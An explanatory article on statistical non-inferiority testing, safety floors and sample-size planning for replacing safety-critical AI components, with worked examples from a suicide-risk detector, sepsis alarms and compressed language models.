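# Non-inferiority margins and safety floors when a safety-critical AI component is replaced

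## What has to be decided when a safety-critical AI component is replaced?

Non-inferiority testing is a statistical method for showing that something new is at most a stated amount worse than something established. It comes from medicine, where drug developers use it to show that a new treatment works nearly as well as the standard one. The same reasoning applies when an organisation replaces AI software that prevents harm. The version in use is called the incumbent, and its proposed replacement is the candidate. Someone has to decide the non-inferiority margin, which is the most by which the candidate may be worse than the incumbent. Someone also has to decide the floor, which is the minimum level the candidate must reach regardless of how the incumbent performs.

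A component is a part of a larger system that does one identifiable job and that engineers can swap without rebuilding the rest. It is safety-critical if people can get hurt when it fails. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, gives a more exact definition. It defines a safety component as one that either fulfils a safety function, meaning it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or would endanger them if it failed. The EU rewrote the definition because the old one risked covering too much. Software that only adjusts a car's seat heating for comfort is now excluded, unless its failure could burn someone.

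A content-safety classifier, for example, scores each message for dangers such as self-harm, and a score above a set threshold blocks the message or brings in a human. A pedestrian detector marks where people are in a car's camera images, and other software then decides whether to brake. A sepsis alarm monitors hospital records for signs of sepsis, the organ failure that an infection can cause. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

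Components like these routinely make mistakes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) attributes this to incomplete sensing (a camera cannot see behind a parked van) and to the statistical nature of machine learning. Designers therefore choose an accuracy target by weighing the cost of more training data against the error rate and the cost of catching errors elsewhere in the system. The same report reproduces a typical driverless-car design with eight vision components in the perception subsystem alone. How much a pedestrian detector's errors matter depends on which of them other parts of the system can compensate for.

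### How components get replaced

Some replacements are obvious, as when a hospital installs version 2 of its alarm, but many are not. Retraining means training the same kind of model again on fresher data. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Compression produces a model that needs fewer computing resources, through quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, or distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) adds changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before any user's message. Moving the alarm threshold also counts as a replacement, because it changes which cases set off the alarm even though the model stays the same.

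Balachandran (2026) notes in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that the old and new models agree on 80% to 99.9% of traffic under realistic updates. Anyone who tries a few inputs by hand will therefore see little change from most updates, whether or not they have made things worse.

A change is harder to handle when the operator did not choose it. Many companies rent a language model from a supplier and use it over the internet. Suppliers typically offer a fixed, dated version, and developers and regulators rely on it staying the same. But suppliers may still change their hardware, their serving software or the model, for instance to block a new kind of misuse, and outsiders mostly do not check, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes a supplier swapping one model for another from drift in a model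 that keeps its name. Both have much the same effect for the operator of a safety component, because an untested candidate has gone into service.

There is little direct evidence of harm from such changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. This suggested an unannounced change in the supplier's infrastructure, but one failure on one task could also come from the ordinary randomness of a language model's output.

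### Three separate questions

People who ask whether a candidate is "good enough to ship" may be asking whether it is better than the incumbent, whether it is not meaningfully worse (any loss stays within the margin), or whether it is good enough in absolute terms (it reaches the floor). The answers can differ. In the invented figures below, the margin is 1 percentage point, the floor is 85%, and the tests are so large that chance can be ignored.

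| Incumbent catches | Candidate catches | Better? | Not meaningfully worse? | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | yes | yes | no |
| 95.0% | 94.6% | no | yes | yes |
| 97% | 90% | no | no | yes |

The first row describes a big improvement on a bad component. In the last row, the candidate comfortably clears the floor, but adopting it would more than triple the share of dangerous cases that get through, from 3 in 100 to 10 in 100. A candidate that is better on one measure is also not meaningfully worse on that measure, but it may be worse on another.

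Showing that a replacement is better than the old component does not show that it is good enough. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared version 2 with version 1 over 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The hospitals had already switched to version 2, while version 1 kept computing scores silently in the background. Version 2 did better on every metric at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, against 7% to 14% for version 1. Even so, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues set no floor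 for acceptable performance, so their study cannot settle whether version 2 is good enough. A hospital that asked only whether version 2 was better would not learn whether its nurses could handle the alerts.

### Why accept "not meaningfully worse"?

One reason to allow some loss of performance when replacing a safety component is that requiring proven improvement would block harmless changes. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent can pass a test for improvement only by luck, however large the test. The requirement would usually reject that candidate even if it cost a tenth as much to run, or answered in time to interrupt a conversation where the incumbent answers too late.

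Privacy can be another reason to replace a component, because a compressed model may fit on the user's phone, so private messages never leave it. The replacement may also raise fewer false alarms or detect hazards that the incumbent was never built to detect. Simplicity can also be a reason. The data-analysis system in *Sports Agent* (2026), which has no safety role, periodically merges or retires parts of its own configuration, replays the smaller version on held-out test cases, and adopts it if it is not meaningfully worse. *Sports Agent* warns that such pruning can damage behaviour that is rarely needed but useful. This risk is much more serious in a component that exists for rare events.

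Sometimes the operator has to replace the incumbent because the supplier is retiring it. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes a release procedure that falls back to the exact incumbent whenever the evidence for the candidate is insufficient. That works only while the operator can still run the incumbent. Once the incumbent is unavailable, comparisons with it can still help in choosing among candidates, but whether to run any of them depends on the safety floor.

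These reasons are not equally good. A lower computing bill benefits the operator, while the people the component was protecting bear the extra misses, and that conflict affects every argument about how large a margin should be.

### Misses and false alarms

A detector can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. Lowering its detection threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

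When the danger is rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces a lot of false alarms. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues counted 1,345 encounters with sepsis and 31,297 without. Version 2 flagged 60% of the encounters with sepsis and about 17% of those without, which works out to roughly 800 correct alarms, 540 misses and 5,300 false alarms. Only about 13% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis.

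The false alert rate also depends on whether alerts are counted per patient or per score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated the same model at another threshold and found that 14.5% of flagged patients later developed sepsis. Counting every score separately gave about 24 false alerts for each true one, which is likely to tire staff until they stop responding.

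Misses are harder to count because someone has to discover them. The Michigan data label a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so cases that both the alarm and the doctors missed are not counted. The study also excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases in which the patient fell ill within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model cannot score such patients reliably. If those cases count as misses, the catch rate drops from 60% to about 42%.

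In an invented example, a company's chat service uses a detector to look for messages from users at risk of suicide and route them to human help. The company wants to replace this incumbent detector with a candidate, so it runs both on the same 10,000 test messages, all of which people have confirmed came from users at risk. The incumbent catches 9,000 and misses 1,000. The candidate catches 9,140 and misses 860.

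*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar process in a real service. Automated monitoring flags conversations that suggest a serious risk of self-harm, trained staff aim to review them in under an hour, and a person the user has nominated may then be notified. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledges that some content that should have been blocked got through, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity.

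The invented test measures misses but not false alarms, because all 10,000 messages come from people at risk. A candidate that flagged every message on the service would score 10,000 out of 10,000 and overwhelm the human helpers. The company therefore has to set a separate limit on false alarms in advance and check the candidate against it on a separate set of ordinary messages. The limit should apply however many extra at-risk messages the candidate catches, because helpers who cannot get through the queue will reach the people at risk too late.

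US car regulation already sets absolute requirements for automatic emergency braking, with no reference to how last year's model performed. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires that a car under test not hit a pedestrian mannequin. To limit needless braking, a separate clause on false activation requires the automatic system to add less than 0.25 g of deceleration beyond what the driver's own braking would produce. These requirements are hard to meet. In November 2026 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, proposed in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. It said that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light, and it asked for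 data on false braking.

### How far to trust a count

The 10,000 messages are a sample, but the company wants to know what fraction of all such messages a detector would catch, including those nobody has written yet. Another 10,000 would have given a slightly different count for the incumbent, perhaps 8,970 or 9,025, by chance alone, and this variation is called sampling error.

The standard error is the typical size of this sampling error. For a catch rate p measured on n independent messages, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.90 and n = 10,000, that is 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, so the incumbent's interval runs from 89.4% to 90.6%. If the company repeated the measurement many times with fresh messages, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With the same measured rate but only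 100 messages, the interval would run from 84% to 96%.

The candidate's interval is 90.9% to 91.9%, which does not overlap with the incumbent's, so luck is a poor explanation for the 140 extra catches. Both versions read the same messages, so the precision of the estimated gain depends on how many messages one version catches and the other misses, which the two totals do not show.

Confidence intervals account only for random sampling error. If the test messages are unlike the ones the service receives, or the people labelling them made systematic mistakes, a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

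A safety decision usually depends only on whether the detector could be worse than measured. The company can therefore put the whole allowance for error on the unfavourable side and compute a lower confidence bound, 1.645 standard errors below the measured rate, which is 89.5% for the incumbent. A bound computed this way will lie above the true rate in about 5 of 100 repetitions, and this 5% is the one-sided error rate. A non-inferiority test passes a candidate only if the data rule out a loss as large as the margin. Its one-sided error rate is the highest chance of passing a candidate whose true loss equals or exceeds the margin.

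Zhang and colleagues stress that an error rate such as this 5% describes the procedure over repeated samples, not the probability that a particular released model is unsafe. Suppose a team submits 100 candidates, all of them worse than the margin allows. A test with a 5% error rate will stop about 95 of them, but the five or so that it passes will all be unsafe.

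## How does proving "not meaningfully worse" differ from finding no significant drop?

A common way to approve an update is to test for a statistically significant drop in performance and release the candidate if the test finds none. But the test may find none either because performance didn't drop or because there were too few cases to detect a drop. For this reason, Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns engineering researchers that a non-significant result is not evidence that two methods perform equally well.

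A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof: the candidate counts as unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise.

### The hypotheses and the rule

Here, m is the margin and d is the candidate's true catch rate minus the incumbent's, so a negative d is a loss. Every significance test has a null hypothesis, which stands unless the data contradict it, and an alternative hypothesis, which the data have to support.

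| | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis | Mistake with a controlled error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a drop | d = 0 | d < 0 | blocking a candidate that is no worse |
| Non-inferiority test | d ≤ −m | d > −m | passing a candidate that loses m or more |

Both tests may advertise a 5% error rate, but only the non-inferiority test limits how often a harmful candidate gets through.

To run the non-inferiority test, the team computes the lower confidence bound of d and passes the candidate only if that bound is above −m. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, has the same rule with the signs reversed, so the upper bound of the loss must be smaller than the margin. FDA normally takes the bound from a two-sided 95% interval, which makes the one-sided error rate 2.5%.

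In the invented suicide-risk example, the candidate's measured gain is 1.4 percentage points. If the two detectors had no misses in common, they would disagree on 1,860 of the 10,000 messages, the most possible. Even then, the standard error of the gain would be only 0.43 points and the lower bound would be about +0.7, so the candidate passes any margin the company chooses for the average over all messages.

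### Where the interval can fall

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compared compressed versions of Llama 3.1, an open language model, with the originals on 25,282 benchmark questions. The paper tested for a drop but not for non-inferiority. It reports the standard error of each difference, so readers can run both tests.

The table below applies a margin of 2 percentage points. Earlier research on compression treated losses up to that size as negligible, a choice Kübler and colleagues call arbitrary. The last row is hypothetical and repeats the first row's result with a hundredth of the questions, which makes the standard error ten times as large.

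| Compressed version | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Significant drop? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers | +0.04 | −0.33 to +0.41 | no | yes |
| 8-bit attention memory | −0.79 | −1.16 to −0.42 | yes | yes |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 | −2.16 to −1.30 | yes | no |
| Half-pruned network | −2.59 | −3.16 to −2.02 | yes | no |
| 8-bit numbers, about 250 questions | +0.04 | −3.7 to +3.8 | no | no |

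The version with 8-bit attention memory is significantly worse than the original and also non-inferior to it, because there are enough questions to show both that the loss is real and that it is smaller than 2 points. The FDA gives the example of a drug that is "actually inferior" but still meets the non-inferiority standard. The pharmaceutical statisticians' federation EFSPI (2025) points out that two studies with identical results can therefore reach opposite conclusions, only because one was designed to show non-inferiority and the other superiority.

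The procedure Balachandran proposes has two separate verdicts, one that the loss is below the margin and one that there is a loss. If the true loss is between zero and the margin, both verdicts are correct, but the first means "promote the update" and the second means "block it or roll it back". A team should decide in advance what to do when it gets both.

The version with 4-bit weights fails even though its measured loss is less than 2 points, because the data are still compatible with a loss of 2.16. It might pass if tested on more questions, but the pruned version probably wouldn't, because its whole interval lies beyond the margin.

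The hypothetical last row is inconclusive because its interval includes a loss of 3 points, no change and a gain of 3 points. A team that checks only whether the score fell would find no significant drop and release this version based on 250 questions.

### Three release rules

Zhang and colleagues compare three rules a team might use. In each, d̂ is the measured difference, σ is its standard error, and z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate.

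- **Point estimate:** release if d̂ ≥ −m.
- **No detected harm:** release if d̂ + zσ ≥ −m.
- **Non-inferiority:** release if d̂ − zσ ≥ −m.

The point-estimate rule ignores uncertainty. The no-detected-harm rule blocks the candidate only if even the optimistic end of the interval falls short. The non-inferiority rule requires the pessimistic end to be acceptable.

Zhang and colleagues consider a candidate with a true loss of 0.20, four times the margin of 0.05, measured with a standard error of 0.10. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the candidate passes if the measured difference is at least −0.05 − 0.1645, or about −0.21. Because the true difference is −0.20, this happens with probability 0.558. Under the non-inferiority rule, the measured difference must be at least −0.05 + 0.1645, or about +0.11. The candidate would have to measure 0.11 better despite being 0.20 worse, which has a probability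 of 0.00083.

Repeating the calculation with other standard errors shows the effect of collecting more or less data. Compared with a standard error of 0.10, one of 0.05 requires about four times as many cases, and one of 0.30 requires about a ninth as many.

| Standard error | Released by point estimate | Released by no detected harm | Released by non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 8.8% | under 0.001% |
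| 0.10 | 6.7% | 55.8% | 0.083% |
| 0.30 | 30.9% | 87.4% | 1.6% |

Under the no-detected-harm rule, a team that wants to ship a bad update has the best chance if it tests the update on as few cases as possible. The chance of release approaches 95% as the data become less informative, whereas under the non-inferiority rule it never exceeds 5%.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a candidate that had to be acceptable in all 32 segments, with 512 test cases in each. The candidate raised or lowered the score on each case by 0.2. On average, it was better by 0.08 in 31 segments and worse by 0.022 in the other. That loss was just past the margin of 0.02, so every release was a mistake. Over 20,000 simulated trials, the no-detected-harm rule released the candidate 99.7% of the time, the point-estimate rule 40.9% and the non-inferiority rule 2.6%.

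With only one segment, the no-detected-harm rule released the harmful candidate 92.7% of the time. It does worse with more segments because of a standard correction for multiple tests. Running 32 tests for harm produces more false alarms than running one, so each test has to meet a stricter threshold, which makes a real loss easier to miss. The non-inferiority rule doesn't need this correction because the candidate has to pass in every segment.

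A loss of 0.022 barely exceeds the margin of 0.02, so the 99.7% is not the chance of releasing something disastrous. The rule is still very lax, because with these sample sizes a candidate that lost about 0.046 in one segment, more than twice the margin, would have roughly an even chance of release.

The popular point-estimate rule, usually stated as "ship it if the score went up", can accept updates that bring no real improvement. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) checked accepted updates against data that had played no part in choosing them. Across five collections of machine-learning tasks, one of them clinical, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement or a loss. Among updates with a measured gain of half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Random error explains only part of this. The teams in this setup also pick the best of many candidates on the same data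 they use to judge it, so the winner's score is partly luck. Requiring the lower bound of the gain to exceed a minimum, and judging each update on data not used to select it, cut the failures to 1.7% or less. That standard is stricter than non-inferiority because it requires an actual improvement.

The non-inferiority rule more often errs the other way, rejecting good candidates when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues tried a cautious version of it on small digit-recognition models, with only 35 to 37 test images per digit. Every proposed candidate failed, although the best type scored slightly higher on average than the incumbent (94.9% against 94.8%). Keeping the incumbent can also do harm. If the suicide-risk candidate really does catch more messages, then during each week of delay the service fails to help people it could have helped.

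### When the test cannot tell good from bad

The non-inferiority rule protects against small samples but not against a poor set of test cases. Several common defects in the set make two versions look more alike than they are, which can let a worse candidate pass.

Noisy labels are one such defect. Suppose a fifth of the messages in a suicide-risk test came from people who were not at risk, and both detectors treated those messages the same way. A true loss of 1.2 points would then show up as 0.96 points, just inside a 1-point margin. In a test that scores yes-or-no answers, random mislabelling of 10% of cases also shrinks every difference by a fifth. Collecting more cases of the same quality only makes the candidate more likely to pass.

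A benchmark is saturated when every competent version scores close to the maximum. If the test contains only blatant messages, a candidate that is much worse than the incumbent at recognising hints and euphemisms will still score as well.

Easy cases cause problems even when they make up only part of the test. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times, with some randomness added, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark. The model got 5,604 of the questions either right every time or wrong every time. They recommend removing such questions to save money, and they show that this does not weaken a test for a drop, because the difference and its standard error grow in the same proportion.

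A non-inferiority test behaves differently because its margin stays fixed when easy messages are added. Suppose the candidate loses 2 points on messages that could go either way, and the team adds three messages that neither version would ever miss for each of these. The overall loss falls to 0.5 points, so a candidate that would have failed a 1-point margin now passes. This is legitimate if easy messages are equally common in the real service, since 0.5 points is then the true average loss. It is misleading if easy messages make up a larger share of the test than of the service, or if whoever set the margin was thinking of the hard ones.

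Two versions can also look alike because both fail the test. On one set of 5,000 mathematics questions, Kübler and colleagues found that even the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored close to zero, because the scoring software misread its answers. They left those questions out. Including them would have made every compressed version look better than it was, because every version, including the original, failed them.

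Drug regulators call the missing property assay sensitivity. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines it as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The factors it lists as reducing this ability include misclassified outcomes, patients who do not have the disease, and patients who would have recovered anyway. These have close parallels in software testing.

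Sloppy work tends to hide a drug's benefit in a trial meant to show that the drug is better, so the sponsor has good reason to be careful. In a non-inferiority trial, sloppy work can produce the result the sponsor wants by shrinking the observed difference between treatments. The 2001 guidance notes that some errors instead increase the scatter in the data, which widens the confidence interval and makes non-inferiority harder to show. Sponsors therefore have good reason to fix errors that add scatter, but much less reason to fix errors that shrink the difference.

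### Including a version known to be worse

The most direct check in medicine is a trial with three groups, which receive the new drug, the established drug and a placebo. If the established drug clearly beats the placebo, the trial could distinguish a working treatment from a useless one. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European medicines regulator, describes this design as scientifically ideal but often hard to justify, because some patients go without a drug that is known to work. Software teams mostly avoid that problem because they can run a bad detector on stored messages without leaving anyone unprotected.

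The company in the example could run a third detector, known to be worse than the incumbent, on the same 10,000 messages. If this detector passes the non-inferiority test, the company should not trust a pass by the candidate.

The third detector should be worse by only slightly more than the margin, because a test that catches a broken detector may still miss a loss of 2 points. Kübler and colleagues' method flagged all three of their 4-bit versions, but one of those had fallen from 57% to 18%, apparently because of a software bug, and almost any test would have caught it. They also tested four versions that should in theory have matched the original exactly. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, but the method correctly flagged none of the four.

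How the team makes the worse version also matters. Discarding 2% of the incumbent's alerts at random causes a known loss, 1.8 points at a catch rate of 90%. But it removes alerts for blatant and subtle messages alike, so the test would detect the loss even if all its messages were easy. A retired earlier version or a heavily compressed copy is probably better, because its extra misses are more likely to be hard cases. The team then needs separate evidence of how much worse that version is, for instance from a more difficult set of messages. EMA asks drug companies to specify in the trial plan how they will assess assay sensitivity. It makes sense to specify the check in advance here too, because a team that has already seen its candidate pass will be tempted to explain away a failed check.

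### Non-inferiority is not equivalence

A non-inferiority test checks only for losses. An equivalence test also rules out large gains, so the whole two-sided interval has to lie between −m and +m. Krishnamachari gives the example of a lightweight job scheduler whose average delay differs from a heavier one's by between −1.1% and +1.4%. The two are equivalent within limits of ±2%.

The suicide-risk candidate would fail an equivalence test with limits of 1 point because its measured gain of 1.4 points is too large. A gain in catch rate is no reason to reject a candidate. Only a loss does harm, so the one-sided test is the right one. False alarms also call for a one-sided test, to rule out an unacceptable increase, much as EMA describes for the side effects of a new drug.

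An equivalence test suits quantities that can cause trouble in both directions, such as the share of all messages that the detector sends to human helpers. A large rise would overwhelm the helpers, and a large fall might mean that the detector has started missing people at risk.

The distinction also affects how a team may describe its result. FDA cautions that a successful non-inferiority trial rarely supports calling a new drug "equivalent" or "similar" to the old one. Likewise, a team that passes a candidate on a non-inferiority test and then calls it "equivalent to the current version" in a release note claims more than it has shown. For example, the version with 8-bit attention memory passed at a 2-point margin even though it was measurably worse than the version it would replace.

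## How much test data does the comparison need?

The number of cases a non-inferiority test needs depends mainly on how often the two versions disagree. A team should therefore run both on the same cases and compare the results case by case.

### The same cases for both versions

If the company in the suicide-risk example tested the incumbent on one set of 10,000 messages and the candidate on another, one set might happen to contain more veiled messages, and the detector tested on it would look worse. Testing both detectors on the same messages removes that source of luck and lets the company compare their results on each message.

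| | Candidate catches | Candidate misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent catches | 8,650 | 350 | 9,000 |
| Incumbent misses | 490 | 510 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,140 | 860 | 10,000 |

A flip is a case that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Here the candidate newly catches 490 of the 10,000 messages and newly misses 350, for a total of 840 flips. Churn, the share of all cases that are flips, is therefore 8.4%. The difference in catch rate is (490 − 350)/10,000, or +1.4 percentage points. The other 9,160 messages don't affect this difference because both detectors treat them alike.

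Comparing false alarms requires a second table, built from ordinary messages. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* describes the same approach for medical diagnostic tests, where every subject takes both tests and the results go into one table for people who have the disease and another for people who don't.

Published comparisons don't always test both models on the same cases. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gathered public test results for compressed language models and their originals. In 36 of the comparisons, the two runs had no questions in common. Readers could not tell this from the leaderboard scores. The scoring also has to match. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting answers from the same text raised one model's mathematics score from 23% to 57%.

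### The paired standard error

To get the standard error, give each message a score of +1 if the candidate newly catches it, −1 if the candidate newly misses it, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the measured difference, 0.014. The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Since the square is 1 for a flip and 0 for everything else, the average square is simply the churn:

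variance = churn − difference² = 0.084 − 0.014² = 0.0838

The standard error is √(0.0838/10,000) = 0.0029, or 0.29 points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 1.4 ± 0.57, or about 0.8 to 2.0 points.

If each detector were tested on a separate set of messages, the variances of the two catch rates would add up to 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.914 × 0.086 = 0.1686. The standard error would be 0.41 points and the interval 0.6 to 2.2. To match the precision of the paired test, the company would need about 20,000 messages per detector, or 40,000 in total instead of 10,000.

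Pairing helps because the two detectors tend to miss the same messages. They both missed 510 messages, whereas we would expect only about 86 (10% of the candidate's 860 misses) if their misses were unrelated.

Some teams run both versions on the same cases but calculate the standard error as if each version had been tested on different cases. For a typical compressed language model, with accuracy around 50% and churn around 10%, Kübler and colleagues calculate that this makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. The inflated error hides real losses in a test for a drop in accuracy. It also makes good candidates fail a non-inferiority test, which is safer but wastes most of the data.

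### Churn is usually much larger than the net change

In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) retrained the language model BERT for several text-classification tasks, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting point of training. On four tasks, accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point, but between 2.3% and 4.2% of test cases went from right to wrong. Moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy at spotting duplicate questions by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.8% of cases went from right to wrong.

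Singh found a similar pattern in 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The median churn was 12% and the median net change was 2.2 points, a ratio of about 5.4. The two scores were identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 geography questions, compression made 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, so the score stayed the same even though a third of the answers had flipped.

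High churn makes a loss harder to rule out, even when the candidate is no worse. It can also shift protection from some people to others. The company should read the 350 newly missed messages whatever the test result, because they may have something in common.

A low net change may also not hold when the model is rebuilt. Singh compared two popular compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on four models and two benchmarks. Both methods use a small sample of text to adjust the compressed model, and Singh repeated each comparison with five different samples. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on which sample was used. The standard error doesn't cover this variation, so a team should test the exact build it intends to release and test again if it rebuilds.

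### The planning formula

Before the test, the team has to choose its power, which is the probability that an acceptable candidate passes. Suppose the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent. Its measured difference will then scatter around zero with a standard error of √(churn/n). The candidate passes if the measured difference, minus z for error times the standard error, is above −m. For this to happen with the chosen power, the margin has to be at least (z for error + z for power) standard errors wide. Solving for n gives:

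n = (z for error + z for power)² × churn / m²

With a 5% one-sided error rate and 80% power, the z values are 1.645 and 0.842. For 8.4% churn and a 2-point margin, n = 2.487² × 0.084 / 0.02², or about 1,300 messages. The table gives n for other margins at the same churn and error rate.

| Margin | Cases for 80% power | Cases for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 580 | 800 |
| 2 points | 1,300 | 1,800 |
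| 1 point | 5,200 | 7,200 |
| 0.5 points | 20,800 | 28,800 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed, because m is squared. The company's 10,000 messages would support a margin of about 0.7 points at 80% power. Only messages from people at risk count toward these numbers, and such messages may be a tiny part of the traffic. Each segment that has to pass its own test needs the same number of cases.

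The formula assumes no true difference. If the candidate is really 1 point worse, it has only 1 point to spare under a 2-point margin, so it needs about 5,200 messages instead of 1,300. If it is really 1.4 points better, about 450 are enough. Planning for such a gain is risky, because if the gain is zero, a test with 450 messages will pass the candidate only 43% of the time.

A benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide to how many cases a comparison needs. For typical compressed models at a 2-point margin, Singh's tables list a required sample of 2,164 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, but only 749 from GPQA, a set of harder science questions. GPQA requires fewer because compression flips fewer of its answers.

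The team often doesn't know the churn before the test. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for it based on the two expected catch rates. If both detectors catch 90% of messages, churn can be anywhere from zero to 18%, the level it would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. Planning for 18% would take about 2,800 messages. To avoid testing more messages than necessary, the team can start with a guess, count the flips partway through and recalculate. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* develops such a method for medical tests. The partway count should include only the total number of flips, because their direction would reveal which version is ahead and could influence the decision to continue.

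### What happens with too few cases

In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, Patodiya (2026) tested compressed coding models on 542 programming tasks. In one comparison, a smaller model solved 366 tasks and a larger, more heavily compressed one solved 363. There were 48 tasks that only the smaller model solved and 45 that only the larger one solved, so churn was 17%. The 90% confidence interval for the smaller model's advantage runs from −2.4 to +3.5 points. The lower end of this interval is also the one-sided 95% lower bound, so the smaller model would pass a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin but fail one with a 2-point margin.

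According to the planning formula, comparing two equally good models with this much churn takes about 1,200 tasks for 80% power at a 3-point margin. With 542 tasks, the chance of passing is only about 50%. Patodiya also acknowledges that the 3-point margin was chosen after seeing the data. This makes the pass weaker evidence, because the 5% error rate holds only for a margin fixed in advance.

The method of calculation can also matter when a result is close to the threshold. After Patodiya corrected for testing several model sizes, two other comparisons had p-values of 0.051 under one standard method and 0.041 under another, on either side of the 5% threshold. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares versions of a common test for paired results and finds that the exact conditional version, which Kübler and colleagues use, has considerably less power in small samples than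 close alternatives. A team should therefore choose its method, as well as the margin, before testing.

### Published claims of equivalence

Singh also checked whether published claims that a compressed model is as good as its original had enough evidence. Of 17 claims from research papers, model descriptions and suppliers' documents, 16 met the audit's inclusion rule. None of the 16 had a margin declared in advance, and none came with question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim, so outsiders could not run a paired test.

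Five of the claims came with too little information to assess. Singh judged the other 11 against a 2-point margin, using churn estimated from similar models because none of the sources reported it. Ten had enough test questions. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, had 1,838 questions and needed an estimated 2,010, but 1,838 would have been enough if churn were slightly lower. In this small sample, claims that readers couldn't check were a bigger problem than tests that were too small.

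The wider collection of 1,707 comparisons looks worse, because about 70% of them had too few questions either to show equivalence within 2 points or to detect a difference.

Singh's planning formula appears to understate how many cases an equivalence test needs. Like the formula above, it uses 0.842 for 80% power, which is correct for a one-sided non-inferiority test. But an equivalence test also has to rule out a large gain. If the true difference is zero, each half of the test fails 20% of the time. The two halves fail on different samples, so the model passes both only 60% of the time. For 80% power overall, each half may fail only 10% of the time, so 0.842 becomes 1.282 and n increases by a factor of (2.927/2.487)², or about 1.4. Singh's appendix justifies the one-sided error term but not the power term.

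The correction doesn't change the audit's result for the ten claims with enough questions, because each of those tests could detect a difference of half the margin or less. It doesn't affect the suicide-risk detector either, because its one-sided test still needs 1,300 messages, compared with 1,800 for an equivalence test.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Labelling, which means having people decide the right answer for each case, is often the most expensive part of a test. Balachandran starts from the fact that only cases on which two versions disagree can contribute to the difference in their error rates. If the versions disagree on 0.5% of cases, the candidate's error rate can be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the incumbent's, even if the candidate is wrong every time they disagree. A team can measure disagreement without labels by running both versions on live traffic.

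Balachandran's procedure has two stages. If the disagreement rate is provably below the tolerance (the margin), the team approves the update without labels. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements, and the team keeps updating a confidence interval for the difference. The interval remains valid however often they check it, so they can stop as soon as the answer is clear. Another AI model may flag the disagreements that look most suspicious. A bad suggestion wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result. Choosing cases because their outcome is already known, for instance because a user complained, does invalidate it.

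If the team labels only the inputs on which the old and new components disagree, the number of labels needed grows with (disagreement rate)²/tolerance². If it labels randomly chosen traffic instead, the number grows with (disagreement rate)/tolerance². At 8.4% disagreement, labelling only disagreements should therefore take about one-twelfth as many labels, ignoring constants.

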